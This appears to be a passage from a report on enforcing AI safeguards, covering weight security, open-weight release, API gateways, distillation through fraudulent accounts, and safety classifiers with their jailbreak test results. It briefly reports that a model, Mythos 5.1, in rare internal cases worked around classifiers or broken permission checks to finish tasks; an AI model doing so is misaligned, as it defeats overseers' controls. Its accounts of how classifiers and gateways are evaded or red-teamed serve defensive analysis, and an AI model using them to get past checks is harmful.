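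By October 19, Anthropic had prototyped its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. Most of the work was running workloads in prototype environments to find out how much productivity would fall. The company also listed the controls it would need, began putting them into production, and said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. A separate inference verification prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

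The prototype makes isolated work look more practical than it did in May, but Anthropic did not focus on the physical security that should accompany it. This is a serious gap because once a network is isolated, doors, disks and people become the main ways for weights to get out. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting such a network in shielded rooms with interlocking entrance doors and never letting anyone work there alone. These rooms take years to plan and build.

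The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The draft is meant to protect models this capable, and one might exist a year or more before the rooms are built.

### A gated download that leaked

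In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the public forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked websites to remove some copies but couldn't recall the rest.

Meta's review of applicants failed the first criterion. It controlled downloads from Meta, but every approved researcher then had a copy that others could obtain without applying. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a license that allowed most commercial use.

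Developers can now keep control of a model by letting outsiders use it without giving them the weights. Anthropic, for example, asks partners who test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models to work in a sealed environment that can reach only the model's API. Testers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so they have no copy to leak.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak presumably doesn't count because Meta had distributed the copies itself. The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep it secret. The report also notes that some developers have made no public commitments about security.

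### Releasing weights on purpose

Some companies publish weights deliberately, and that decision is their last enforcement point for the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never make them private again. Anthropic could discard three days of flawed training, and PyPI could withdraw a malicious package, but neither remedy exists for published weights.

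There is a range of options between keeping a model secret and publishing it.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for selected testers | The developer | Any tester and any request |
| Hosted, for customers | The developer | Any customer and any request |
| Gated download | Approved users | New applicants |
| Open download | Anyone | Nothing |

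In a staged release, the developer moves down this table and looks for problems at each step. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time and evidence and gives defenders a head start, but the developer keeps no control after the last step.

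The final test therefore has to be stricter than for a hosted model. Users can train a published model further, and this can remove its safeguards, whether or not they intend it to. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a model could do after further training, and to set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities than they would for a model behind an API. They sort models into three zones. Green-zone models may be released openly, yellow-zone models need a restricted or staged release, and red-zone models stay unpublished pending re-evaluation.

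They also recommend comparing a model with what is already available, since publishing an ability that anyone can get elsewhere adds little risk. This test is reasonable for a single model, but when many companies apply it, each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

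### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that stays with the weights, because nobody can recover what a model never learned just by removing its refusals. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than models that developers had patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

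Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. A newer approach trains selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can withhold when it publishes the rest of the model. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

Filtering probably works better for making pathogens than for hacking. Hacking draws on many of the ordinary programming skills that developers want to keep, so a filter that preserves those skills may also preserve much of the hacking ability. Making pathogens depends more on specialized knowledge, which is easier to leave out. Filtering can also hurt defenders, because knowing how attacks work helps people protect their systems.

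### The case for publishing

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that an API doesn't allow. They can check the developer's claims and look for flaws the developer missed. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. People who run a model themselves also know which version and which instructions they are using. Users of xAI's Grok could not be sure of this when someone changed its prompt without review.

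Open weights also help defenders. A hospital that has suffered a break-in can analyze its records with an open model on its own machines, without sending patient data to another company. Security teams can adapt an open model to their own systems and keep using it if a provider raises prices or cuts them off. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. An enforcement point that only one company controls gives that company power over everyone who depends on the model.

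Supporters and critics of releasing weights disagree mainly about whether defenders can use a new model faster than attackers can. The answer may differ by field. A software company can patch a vulnerability within days of learning about it, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer. A developer that waits can still publish later, but published weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to wait when the answer is unclear. In the meantime, though, defenders go without the model, and other developers may publish something similar.

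### What platforms can still do

After publication, some control passes to the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and to the companies that run models for others. A distribution site can verify who is downloading a model, warn users about its risks or remove it. A hosting company can monitor its customers' use and cut off abusers. Hosting companies matter most for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run these models on their own. Similarly, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

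However, each platform can refuse only its own users. Removing a model from one site leaves any copies on other sites or private disks in place. People also upload modified versions, and Tse and colleagues note that these don't reliably keep the original's use restrictions. Developers can put identifying marks in the weights to help trace such versions, but a determined user can remove the marks.

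Corrections spread unevenly for the same reason. A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it. Anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old version.

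## API gateways: who may use the model

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse requests at its API gateway for as long as it sells the model, because every request from a paying customer must pass through the gateway. But the gateway has little evidence about who those customers are, often just an API key, a payment record and a network address.

### One request, from key to answer

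Suppose an accounting firm builds a tool that summarizes invoices. Each time the tool calls the model, it sends the invoice and an API key, a long secret string that the model's developer issued to the firm. The gateway looks up the key to find the account it belongs to and the organization that pays for that account. If the key is unknown or revoked, the gateway returns an error and the invoice never reaches the model.

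Looking up every key in a central database is slow, so a gateway may remember the results. If it remembers a result for five minutes, a revoked key can keep working for up to five minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder's skepticism about remembering the results of checks applies here.

The gateway then checks whether the organization may use the model it requested and whether it has reached its rate limit. A common method gives each organization a bucket that holds b permits and refills at r permits per minute. Each request uses one permit, and the gateway refuses requests while the bucket is empty. The gateway therefore accepts at most b + rt requests from an organization in t minutes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, gives Anthropic's limits as of May 2026. Customers on the lowest tier could send 50 requests per minute, and those on Tier 4 could send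 4,000, with separate limits on the amount of text.

Some gateways also apply rules about where the customer is or where the model runs. OpenAI offers free access only in listed countries, and Anthropic lets customers confine processing to the United States. Ansari notes that the available records show where a provider admitted and routed a request, but not which hardware processed it.

If all the checks pass, the gateway logs the request and forwards it to the serving machines.

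### Rules that need only a name and a count

Some safety requirements need nothing more than this information, and others depend on facts the gateway doesn't have.

| Requirement | What the gateway needs |
|---|---|
| Only approved organizations may use this model | The organization's identity |
| No organization may send more than a million requests a day | Its identity and a running count |
| A customer banned for misuse may not return | The identity of the people behind each new account |
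| Nobody may get help making a weapon | The content of the request and the answer |
| No competitor may train a model on the answers | What the customer does with the answers later |

A gateway can enforce an approved list or a daily cap without reading the text. Both are safety properties in Schneider's sense. A ban is harder to enforce because it applies to people, while the gateway checks accounts. If a banned customer opens a second account under another name, the gateway has no record connecting the two.

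Enforcing the rule about weapons requires reading the text, which the safety classifiers behind the gateway do. The rule about competitors has the same problem as the earlier fermentation example, because an honest customer and a competitor can send identical requests.

### Tiers, licenses and selected users

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings draw on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and two cloud services that sell access to models from several developers, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock.

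Per-deployment licensing gives access only to identified, authorized customers under documented terms. A provider can grant access to a whole organization, one of its projects or a single key. All four providers offer such licensing, so this mechanism gets the top rating. Amazon and Google attach permissions to accounts and to roles within a customer's organization. Anthropic has four numbered tiers plus monthly invoicing. OpenAI has a free tier and five paid ones, and customers qualify for the highest after paying $1,000.

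Those thresholds mostly address credit risk. A customer who has paid $1,000 is more likely to pay future bills than a new one, but a hostile company can also pay $1,000. The tiers still help because they limit how much a new customer can do before anyone has had a chance to notice a problem.

The top rating means only that a commercial product exists. Ansari separately judges each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model) with three levels of capability. Licensing is adequate against three of the twelve, partly effective against two and inadequate against one. It doesn't apply to the other six, such as people who retrain a model before anyone deploys it. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a government that runs models on its own machines. These are one researcher's judgments, although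 a second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and gave the same rating on five.

Developers are more selective with their strongest models, refusing access to any customer who has not been added to a list. Google has a separate consent procedure for designated advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that OpenAI has given organizations including UK banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialist security model.

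A short list of approved organizations makes real identity checks practical, since staff can phone a few hundred organizations but not a few million. However, the developer approves organizations, while the people using the model are their employees and contractors. If a bank gives its key to a contractor, the contractor's requests look like the bank's. The restriction is therefore only as strong as the weakest approved organization's control over its keys. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring individual logins, or by accepting a key only from network addresses the customer has registered, an option OpenAI offers to enterprise customers.

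### One model, several gateways

Customers can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and each seller has its own gateway. A company that keeps its data with Amazon may prefer to buy there because it already has a contract, a security approval and a monthly bill. Many companies also put their own proxy in front of the seller's gateway to set department budgets and keep the real API key away from employees. LiteLLM, whose compromised releases came up earlier, is software for such proxies.

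The two arrangements have opposite effects on a rule. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the sets of people whom three gateways admit. If the gateways are parallel routes to the same model, as with three sellers, the people who can use the model are

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃,

which is everyone whom at least one gateway admits. A ban at the first gateway removes someone from A₁, but they keep their access if they are also in A₂. If the gateways stand one behind another, a request must pass all of them, and the people who can use the model are

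A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃.

A corporate proxy in front of Anthropic's gateway, for example, can only reduce the number of people who get through. It also hides individual users from the gateway, which may receive a single company key for a thousand employees.

A cloud seller can also add its own rules to the developer's. Google runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Claude. It also logs prompts and responses for 60 days on designated models, whatever the developer's retention policy. Ansari points out that the seller's rules strengthen enforcement, but customers cannot configure them or appeal. Google's rules apply only to people who buy through Google.

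A rule applies everywhere only if every gateway to the model enforces it, including any that the company set up for testers or its own staff. The gateways also have to identify the same customer across sellers, even if one seller lists a registered company and another only an email address. They have to share their request counts, because a limit of 50 requests per minute at each of three sellers would let one customer make 150. A new ban has to reach every gateway promptly, and a gateway that can't get the current ban list should refuse requests. The serving machines must reject any request that did not come through an approved gateway.

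Alternatively, every gateway could query one decision service, run by the developer, before forwarding a request. That would turn several controls into a single dominator, which is much easier to check. But cloud sellers would have to tell the developer who their customers are, even though the developer competes for those customers. An outage of the service would also stop sales everywhere if the gateways failed closed.

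Sellers also differ in what records they keep and for how long. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator tracing one customer across sellers may find that some of the records have already been deleted.

Unofficial sellers add routes to a model that its developer never approved. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer the same models as official APIs. The auditors found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of which model was answering, so buyers may not get the model they pay for.

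Guan proposes that a trusted issuer sign a record tying each answer to the request that produced it. A customer could then detect unauthorized changes made in transit. The signature would not prove which weights produced the answer, and a dishonest issuer could sign anything. The scheme protects honest customers from dishonest sellers, but it would not restrict who can use the model.

### Stolen keys and false accounts

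On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organizations on defending against them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's explanation that these attacks cost little because attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The coverage does not include figures for how many attackers used each, which matters for judging gateways because stricter checks would hinder the resellers' customers but have no effect on someone running an open model.

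Some of the access comes from theft. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. The victim pays the bill and may also get the blame, since the logs show the victim's account. According to the NCSC, forgotten keys that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes because of AI.

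The fairly ordinary remedies for stolen keys are to make keys expire, restrict them to registered addresses, and limit their spending. None of these stops every theft, but a key that expires tonight and has a $50 spending limit is worth much less to a reseller than one with neither restriction. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

False accounts are a different problem because no key has been stolen. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they used the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate in general,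 but it said these companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where it sells. OpenAI told a US House committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The copying continued on a larger scale. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. That is more than nine times the February total for all three companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September involved stolen credit cards and API keys as well as fraudulent accounts.

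Rate limits would have done little to prevent this. At its peak, the Alibaba traffic was nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. Anthropic's lowest tier permitted 50 requests per minute, or 72,000 a day, which is over 80 times as many. This comparison is rough because an exchange may involve more than one request and limits differ between kinds of account. Even so, a limit low enough to interfere with these accounts would have made the model useless to an ordinary programmer. A party that controls N accounts has a real limit of N(b + rt), and the gateway cannot measure N.

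Anthropic noticed both sets of campaigns, and says it disrupted the ones it disclosed in September. The requests went through the gateway like anyone else's, so they did not strictly bypass it, but the evidence of identity that the gateway relied on failed. Anderson's study assumed that users were reliably identified and that an administrator decided who appeared in the table of permissions, whereas a service with online sign-up lets strangers add themselves to that table.

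Even when an account is genuine, the prompts may come from someone other than its holder. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic also alleged that Chinese labs forwarded their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Some of the prompts contained sensitive military and government information. The people who wrote them presumably did not know that a US company was receiving them.

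### What stricter checks would cost

The obvious response is to require better proof of identity, as banks do. Anthropic's privacy policy already provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances, but collecting them from every customer would be a much bigger step.

Suppose a million people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are impostors. A check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants would stop 900 impostors and turn away 9,990 honest people, about eleven for each impostor stopped. Those turned away would probably include a disproportionate number of students, refugees and others who lack the right documents. The 100 impostors who passed the check could each still serve many users.

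Identity checks also create a privacy risk. People put medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work into prompts, and a log that links these to passports is dangerous to keep and attractive to thieves. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy law permits as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need. A bank's check covers the person who owns the money, but many AI accounts belong to businesses whose software passes along requests from thousands of their own customers, so verifying the account holder does not identify the actual users.

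These drawbacks are much easier to justify for a few powerful models. If 500 organizations apply to use a restricted model, a 1% error rate would mean about five are wrongly rejected, and a person could review their appeals. Most people could keep using ordinary models with an email address and a credit card.

Stronger identification can also widen access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face's defenders tried to analyze the evidence with hosted models, but Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point* reports that the models' safeguards kept blocking them. They switched to running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours. The classifiers could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. A gateway that had verified the defenders beforehand could have applied looser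 content rules to them, which seems a better use of identity checks than screening everyone who wants help with an essay.

Stricter checks achieve less when attackers have good alternatives to the hosted model. If an open model is nearly as capable, an attacker whom the gateway refuses can switch to it and lose only a little quality and some convenience. The case for checking is therefore strongest for abilities that no open model has yet, and it weakens as open models catch up.

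### The gateway against the three criteria

A single gateway can be impossible for an outside attacker to bypass, provided the serving machines reject requests from anywhere else. If several companies sell access to the model, each needs a gateway protected in this way. Employees who can load the weights on another machine can still bypass the gateway.

Customers cannot edit an API gateway's code, but they can influence its decisions because they supply much of the information it uses, including their names and addresses. Inside the company, anyone who can change a customer's tier can give that customer access to a restricted model. Requiring a second approver for tier changes would constrain employees but not the leadership, as with the earlier controls.

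The rules are easy to verify because looking up a key and comparing a count with a limit takes little code. The trusted computing base is far larger than that code, and the developer runs only part of it. It includes the sign-up process, the payment company, every reseller's identity checks and every customer's handling of its keys. Like the training cluster, the gateway can't distinguish a key's owner from an AI agent using that key.

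## Inference serving: checks on what goes in and out of the model

An API gateway can identify who sent a request, but it doesn't check the text. Safety classifiers, which run on or beside the machines that hold the model, check the text and can block a harmful request even if the customer has a valid key. Unlike a request counter, a classifier has to interpret what text means, so it can let harmful text through even when it is correctly placed.

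### From prompt to streamed answer

A serving machine splits the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and runs them through the model. The model generates its answer one token at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending each token as it appears, because customers dislike waiting a minute for the full answer.

An input classifier reads the prompt and can refuse it before the model starts writing. An output classifier reads the answer. An exchange classifier reads both together, which helps because an answer that looks harmless alone may look harmful beside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built at Anthropic that judges the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches as the model produces it.

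Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second, and a classifier checks them in batches of 50, taking 0.2 seconds per batch. If the service holds each batch until the classifier approves it, the check is an enforcement point for the whole answer, and the customer sees the first words about 0.7 seconds late. If the service sends tokens immediately and cuts the stream after a bad verdict, the check is not an enforcement point for the whole answer, because the customer may already have 70 tokens that the classifier would have blocked, and the service can't take them back.

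Output is easier to check when the model acts as an agent, because an instruction to a tool has no effect until the program around the model carries it out. The system can wait for the complete instruction and check it first.

A classifier that runs as a separate model can also be slow or unreachable. A service that fails closed withholds any text without a verdict, so a classifier outage becomes an outage for every customer. Releasing unscreened text after a time-out avoids this, but then some text goes unchecked even though all of it is routed through the classifier. A service that already sends suspicious requests to a weaker model can do the same when a verdict is missing, which is less disruptive than withholding the text.

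### Making the check cheap enough for all traffic

Screening every token with a second language model takes a lot of compute. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In testing, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

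That system used separate input and output classifiers. Replacing them with one exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more. Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a fraction r, the average cost is

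c₁ + r·c₂.

In one version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what the large classifier would use to check everything. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because flagged traffic is checked again rather than refused immediately.

About 77% of the remaining cost was the small classifier, so the next step was to replace it with something almost free. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, which the serving system normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

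p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One odd token could set off a false alarm, so in training Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a run of consecutive tokens before the squeezing step.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic, and a second stage makes the decision by combining a probe with a separate classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a shadow deployment, where it classified real requests without affecting the answers, it flagged 0.05% of traffic.

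Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model judges the exchanges that score between a probe's two thresholds. Moving the thresholds apart sends more exchanges to the language model, which costs more.

### How much the tests prove

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system and made 198,000 attempts to attack it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that this is the lowest rate of any system it has tested.

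The ranking depends on very few successes. The first-generation system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, the exchange classifier two in 226,000, and the cascade without probes five in 569,000. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the first-generation system would have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of showing at most one success in 198,000 attempts. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, are better evidence of improvement. Testers of the first-generation system found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours each on average, but nobody found one for the final system.

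All these figures also depend on the attacker. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of test question and biological weapons classifier. Hours of human red-teaming without a break-in are therefore weaker evidence of security than when the company measured them.

### Wider margins for stronger models

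The 0.05% figure comes from classifiers for one kind of danger on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. As Anthropic's models became more dangerous, the company chose to block far more. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could have delayed the model while refining the classifier, but people who weren't asking about biology would then have waited weeks or months for it.

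*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, an outside testing company, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. The classifiers had therefore blocked more than a third of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. In a fallback, a less capable model answers instead. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the version current in November 2026, most of Anthropic's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to configure this themselves. A false alarm therefore usually means the customer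 gets a somewhat worse answer, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate.

Fallback also changes what the classifier enforces, because the customer may still get help with a cybersecurity task, but only as much as the older model can give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently across the company's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. They also flagged practically every example in Anthropic's collection of harmful exchanges. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

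The classifier still can't observe a customer's purpose, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker differs from a hired security tester in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The company therefore designed Fable 5's classifiers to block both. They also blocked many lower-risk requests as a safety margin. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allows searches for flaws in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source and attackers often don't. The classifier can enforce this rule in place of one about intent, but it will wrongly block defenders who have only the compiled program.

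### A classifier that ran and misjudged

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get cybersecurity help that the classifiers were supposed to block. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The controls lasted until June 30.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the help involved only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could also provide it. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

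Anderson's first criterion was met, since the requests had passed through the classifier. The failure was a wrong verdict, not a bypass in the sense used here, so placing the classifier better would not have prevented it.

The second criterion, tamper-proofing, is harder to meet because customers write the text that the classifier judges. Anthropic argues that probes resist manipulation better, because a customer who can steer the model's words has much less control over its activations. Employees who can change a threshold or retrain the classifier can get around it without having to fool it. Anthropic gave reasons for tightening its classifiers in June and loosening one in August, but the serving machines would also have applied an unjustified change. Protection against such changes comes from code review and release approval.

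Ansari notes that further training removes safeguards built into a model but can leave external controls in place. A separate classifier is one such control, as long as requests to the retrained model still go through it. The model itself may also bypass controls. Anthropic found rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, worked around classifiers or broken permission checks. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in them the model was apparently trying to finish the user's task.

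### Testing in place of proof

A learned classifier, like any other language model used as a guard, fails the third criterion. An engineer can verify the few lines of code that withhold an answer until the classifier returns a verdict, but the only evidence that the verdict is right is the classifier's accuracy on examples people thought to collect.

*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good average can be misleading. Its verifier takes a conversation and a list of rules phrased as yes-or-no questions, and reports whether the agent satisfied each rule, violated it, or never faced a situation where the rule applied. It processes the conversation once and reuses the result for every rule. On one chip, it can check 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds, fast enough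 to run while an agent works.

Pitis and colleagues tested versions of it on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits. The most accurate version gave the right verdict 87% of the time. But even the best version approved about 20% of the real violations, mostly with high confidence, so sending only the doubtful verdicts to a person would recover few of them. Pitis and colleagues recommend this kind of verifier for monitoring and escalation, but advise against relying on it alone for enforcement.

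The 20% figure does not apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which have had far more testing and apply one fixed set of rules, whereas the verifier has to handle any rule an operator writes. The verifier also checks only the yes-or-no questions translated from a regulation, so a mistake in translation leaves part of the regulation unenforced however well the verifier performs.

A cascade also helps here. On a different test, with about 14 rules per conversation, the verifier picked the three rules most likely to have been broken, and a larger model judged those. Together they did better than the larger model judging the full list. An operator could reasonably use such a system to stop many violations, as long as nobody treats an approval as proof of compliance.

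### The same weights with fewer checks

Classifiers are attached to the route that serves a model, rather than to its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and are named differently because their safeguards differ. Anyone who reaches the model through the Mythos route can get answers that would be blocked on the Fable route.

Some of these routes are for selected partners. Vetted organizations can apply for looser biology or cybersecurity safeguards through two verification programs. Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 but is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Those customers reach the less restricted model only through this narrow-purpose tool, so the tool's design provides some of the protection that classifiers provide elsewhere.

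Capability tests also need a way around the safeguards, because a classifier that blocks every hacking question would make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic therefore measures hacking ability with the safeguards off, and outside evaluators receive models with reduced safeguards. This is sound testing practice, but it means that the most capable version of a model attempts the most dangerous tasks without its usual checks. Models were running without their usual checks in the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

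The remaining route is internal use by employees, who run agents for research and engineering. An employee might start an agent with settings meant for a test without noticing that they switch protections off. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls on its internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its most advanced models.

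A control against accidents can be simple, because it only has to make the weaker setting hard to choose by mistake. It won't necessarily stop an employee who wants the weaker setting and has permission to use it. Each exemption needs someone to grant it and a system to record it, and both become part of the classifier's trusted computing base. If a vetted customer's exemption list is wrong, requests that should have been blocked will bypass the classifier, however accurate it is.

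### What remote attestation shows

Customers can't see any of this from outside. They receive text, and they have to take the company's word for which model wrote it, whether a classifier ran, and who else read the prompt. Confidential computing offers some evidence about the software. It runs a program in a protected part of a machine whose memory the machine's own administrator can't read. Remote attestation lets a distant user check which program is running there, in roughly these steps:

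1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor computes a hash m of the software loaded into it, called the measurement. It also encrypts the environment's memory.
3. The user's device sends a new random number n. The software in the environment creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one.
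4. The processor signs a report containing m, its firmware version and security settings v, and a hash of n together with the environment's public key p. In symbols, the report is Sign(m, v, H(n, p)).
5. The user's device checks the report and, if everything matches, encrypts the prompt with p.

The signature shows that the report came from a genuine processor. The random number n shows that the report is new, since nobody could have signed n before the device sent it. The settings show whether the firmware is up to date and whether someone has left on a debugging mode that could expose the memory. Including p ties the key to this environment, so an administrator can't substitute another key and read the prompt. Finally, the device compares m with the measurement of the software it expects.

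Large models run mostly on separate AI chips, which need their own attestation. Software on the main processor has to check the chip's attestation report and encrypt the data that passes between the processor and the chip. Otherwise, the protection covers only the main processor.

A matching measurement is informative only if someone has examined the software behind it. The company can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that outsiders can compute the expected m. The weights need a separate check, because the environment often loads them after the processor has taken the measurement. The measured software can hash the weights file and refuse to start if the hash doesn't match the expected value.

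The classifier can also run inside the environment, and it must if the company wants to screen prompts that its own administrators can't read. If the measured software releases an answer only after the classifier approves it, the attestation report shows that the answer had to pass the check. Attestation can prove that the classifier was in place, but it doesn't reduce the classifier's mistakes.

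The user also has to trust the chipmaker, which issues the keys and writes the firmware, and the program on the user's device that performs the comparison. The trusted computing base also includes the serving software inside the environment, and this software can be very large.

Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access. That reply is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers or a curious administrator, but less reassuring for one who distrusts the company running the data center, because that company can open its own servers.

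### Checking which weights produced an answer

Attestation gives evidence about the software on a machine, while inference verification checks whether the answers came from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model with an altered copy or inserted text the model didn't generate. It also complements limits on outgoing data, because those limits have to let answers through.

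A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer by repeating the calculation. It takes the prompt and the finished answer and computes how likely the model was to choose each token. If the serving machine recorded the random numbers it used to choose between likely tokens, the verifier can reproduce nearly every choice. This is faster than generating the answer again because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

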